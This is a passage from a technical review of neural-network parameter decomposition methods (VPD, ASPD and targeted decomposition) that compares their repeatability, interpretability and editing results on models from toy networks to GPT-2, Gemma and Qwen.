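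In the comparison of random seeds described earlier, transcoders trained in the usual way were more repeatable than VPD. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer ones 0.61, while VPD's write and read directions scored 0.48 and 0.52. Transcoders trained on the final output scored lower than VPD, at 0.44 for per-layer and 0.35 for cross-layer. The parts found in each VPD run must add up to the same weights, but this evidently does not make different runs find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

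### From influence to computation

Bushnaq and colleagues then drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones on a given prompt. In the graph for the earlier bracket example, "< u , v >", attention layers 1 and 2 bring information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". Subcomponents in the last two MLP layers then use it to raise the probability of the closing bracket.

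Edits to the original model support this account. Removing one of two MLP subcomponents lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Removing the output subcomponents of attention layer 2 that appear in the graph lowered the probability to 0.02 and raised that of a round closing bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. These attention subcomponents seem to convey which kind of bracket is open.

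But such a graph gives only the strength of each influence, not the function that turns inputs into outputs, so it does not yet explain the computation. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(a + b), another computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and both inputs are 1. Both outputs then rise one for one with each input, so a gradient-based graph gives a and b an influence of 1 each. If b falls to 0, the first neuron still outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The two graphs are identical even though the first neuron can activate with only one input and the second requires both.

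A computational account would include these functions. Gradients can also misjudge how strong an influence is, as they did in APD. A preliminary study of how subcomponents interact inside MLP neurons suggests that the interactions may be simpler than they could have been, which would make a full account easier to write. The researchers find this encouraging but far from conclusive.

They also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the write direction of one so that it strongly raised the probability of the letter "o". The edited model then turned many emoticons into surprised faces.

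For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the same matrix, to make the same change. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit at the same level of success. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and say they deliberately picked an easy case. The experiment does show that the role they had inferred for this subcomponent was accurate enough to predict what an edit would do.

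### A method without the weight sum

Cao and colleagues applied their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), to much larger models. Like VPD, ASPD learns rank-one pieces of a weight matrix. It also trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and assigns one piece to each latent, so a piece is on exactly when its latent is active.

The training loss has one term for reconstructing the activations and another for reproducing the output of the weight matrix. If y is the matrix's true output on an input x, the second term is the average of

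‖ y − Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c ‖²

where g_c is 1 if piece c is switched on and 0 otherwise. A limit on the number of active latents keeps the selection small. The loss contains no weight-sum term. The pieces have to give the right output on real activations, but only in the combinations that the latents select, and nothing makes the complete set add up to the matrix.

The loss above can be zero even when the pieces add up to far more than the matrix. This happens in the earlier layer that multiplies every vector by 5 if every input lies along one of the five directions v and switches on only its own piece, 5vvᵀ. Editing is then less predictable. Subtracting one piece from the matrix makes the output zero for inputs along v, as intended, but it also changes the outputs for inputs along the neighbouring directions by nearly a third of their original size.

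Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. On the intruder test described earlier, where guessing scores 0.20, ASPD scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57 respectively, while VPD scored 0.37, 0.20 and 0.22.

They also removed pieces from the original matrix to see whether the effect was limited to chosen activation features. They divided each method's result by the result of removing random pieces. With a single target feature, ASPD scored 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7, while VPD scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, so VPD's selected pieces worked no better than random ones.

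The result for GPT-2 depends partly on what counts as active. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, as the VPD paper does, VPD's intruder score rose to 0.53. On the larger models it stayed close to chance, so VPD did not scale to them, at least with these settings. One possible cause is the strength of the importance penalty, which is hard to set and was the same for all three models. Adjusting it automatically during training didn't help.

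To test whether the weight-sum term is useful, Cao and colleagues added it to a transcoder that reproduces a single weight matrix, and removed it from a version of VPD that also learns to reproduce the matrix's output. They did not add it to ASPD itself. Each table entry gives the score without the term, then with it. "Meaning match" compares what a piece responds to with the activation feature it most affects, and a score of 0 is chance level.

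| Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder: intruder test | 0.54 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.36 |
| Transcoder: edits relative to random | 3.0 → 1.6 | 4.3 → 2.2 | 2.5 → 2.6 |
| Transcoder: meaning match | 0.94 → 1.14 | 0.27 → 0.17 | 0.64 → 0.22 |
| VPD: intruder test | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.28 → 0.24 |
| VPD: edits relative to random | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 1.1 → 1.1 |
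| VPD: meaning match | 0.72 → 0.45 | −0.06 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.10 |

The term made the transcoder's pieces harder to interpret in all three models, most of all in Qwen. It is less clear that the term made editing worse. In GPT-2 and Gemma, the selected edits were about as well targeted as before (0.049 before and 0.046 after in GPT-2, 0.012 and 0.013 in Gemma). The ratio between selected and random edits fell mainly because edits to random pieces became better targeted.

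This constraint is also an awkward fit for a transcoder, because a piece's read direction determines both when the piece is active and what it contributes. If the constraint changes that direction, it also changes when the piece is active. ASPD and VPD use a separate network to determine when a piece is active, so the same constraint might harm them less.

Cao and colleagues removed the penalty on the size of Delta from VPD and found no consistent difference. This is not surprising, because VPD still defines Delta as whatever is missing from the sum, and the ablation tests still discourage useful computation from staying in Delta. VPD can therefore often do without the penalty, but the experiment did not test what would happen without the sum.

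All these scores come from one matrix per model and a single strength of the weight-sum term. They also measure whether the pieces are understandable and easy to edit, whereas the sum is meant to tie the pieces to the network's actual weights. The researchers believe VPD's ablation tests have valuable properties, including protection against feature splitting, but leave adapting them to ASPD for future work.

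Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to a complete model, decomposing all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. On average, 32 pieces were active per matrix, or about 2,300 per token. They used the result to study a well-known circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found pieces that matched the known roles of several attention heads. For example, removing one pair of query and key pieces from the original weights suppressed most of a head's attention to the repeated name. Some pieces were coarser than expected. One responded to any token that follows a name, although the circuit requires information about which name it was.

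### Decomposing one task at a time

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, kept the exact-sum constraint but did not try to explain the whole network. Their workshop paper introduces targeted parameter decomposition, a method for finding only the mechanisms the network uses on a chosen set of inputs.

When SPD or VPD is run on those inputs alone, as in the GPT-2 experiment with two sentences, the activations lie in only a few directions. What the subcomponents do in any other direction is then arbitrary. They can give the right output on the chosen inputs, but removing them can still have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

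The targeted method therefore trains on two streams of text. On the chosen text, it works much like VPD. Each matrix has a Delta component, defined as before, and an adversary removes whatever amount of it does the most damage, so the subcomponents have to produce the output by themselves. On ordinary text, Delta always stays at full strength. The importance penalty applies to both streams but doesn't count Delta, so the penalty is lowest when mechanisms used only on ordinary text stay in Delta.

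In VPD, Delta should be small and useless. In this method, Delta has the same formula but no size penalty, and it holds most of the network. The components add up to the original weights exactly, although the method is not meant to explain most of those weights.

Targeted decomposition takes much less computation than full decomposition. In the toy model with 100 input features, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three features and recovered exactly three subcomponents of the input matrix. This took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500, and five available subcomponents per matrix were enough. On the language model from the VPD paper, they targeted CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

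When the model ran on these subcomponents alone, its divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text it mostly predicted "the". Many of the subcomponents also help process other text, so removing all of them would harm the model there too. The researchers instead chose some that rarely mattered outside CSS. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it affected only CSS.

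A later experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. In Python, "import numpy as" is usually followed by "np", and "import pandas as" by "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents for these two prompts. Removing the subcomponents specific to either prompt erased that prompt's completion, with almost no effect on other text. When the decomposition was trained on the two prompts alone, without the second stream of text, removing any subcomponent had large side effects, so the second stream clearly helps.

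In a harder test, they swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention matrix and one in an MLP matrix. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even inside ordinary code, and its other predictions barely changed. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the subcomponents match something in the original network, because nothing in training rewards a successful swap. The researchers tried only these two pairs, and memorised phrases are easy to edit.

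The subcomponent counts should be interpreted more cautiously. For the same two prompts in the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents, while the full VPD decomposition marks 1,708 as active. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of the difference to merging. Suppose that on the chosen prompts one subcomponent always adds 2u₁ and another always adds 3u₂. A single rank-one matrix can add the same fixed vector, 2u₁ + 3u₂, so only more varied text would show that there are two mechanisms.

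A low count is almost guaranteed with so little text. The two prompts have three tokens each and both begin with "import", so each matrix receives only five different activation vectors. Five rank-one pieces can always reproduce what a matrix does to five vectors, so 24 matrices never need more than 120 pieces, however complicated the network is. A similar limit applies to the 96 subcomponents found for two sentences in GPT-2 small.

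The choice of text can also split a mechanism, so that only part of it is recovered. In the five-feature model with an added identity matrix, the copying step has rank two. Targeting one feature recovered only the part of the step that copies that feature and left the rest in Delta. Targeting three features recovered the whole step.

Delta can even contain mechanisms that perform the chosen task. If a network has two interchangeable mechanisms, like the backups described earlier, the importance penalty favours keeping one and leaving the other in Delta. The ablation tests don't detect the omission, because the second mechanism makes no difference while the first is present. The sum is exact and the output is correct, but the explanation omits one of the two mechanisms. Someone trying to erase the skill could remove every listed subcomponent and the model would still have it.

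Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such backups by removing one subcomponent at a time, both from the full model and from a version containing only the selected subcomponents. If a subcomponent has a backup in Delta, removing it should do little harm in the full model but clear harm in the reduced one. They first tested this on a toy transformer forced to learn the same copying task in two separate layers, and found many subcomponents with hidden backups. In the 12-layer model, they found no sign of backups in the numpy and pandas decomposition, but some signs in the CSS decomposition.

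The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents because it needs a backup that compensates almost completely, and the researchers regard the CSS result as preliminary. They note that full decompositions have the same problem. It may be worse in the targeted method, where an unused mechanism ends up in Delta with everything else the method is not meant to explain.
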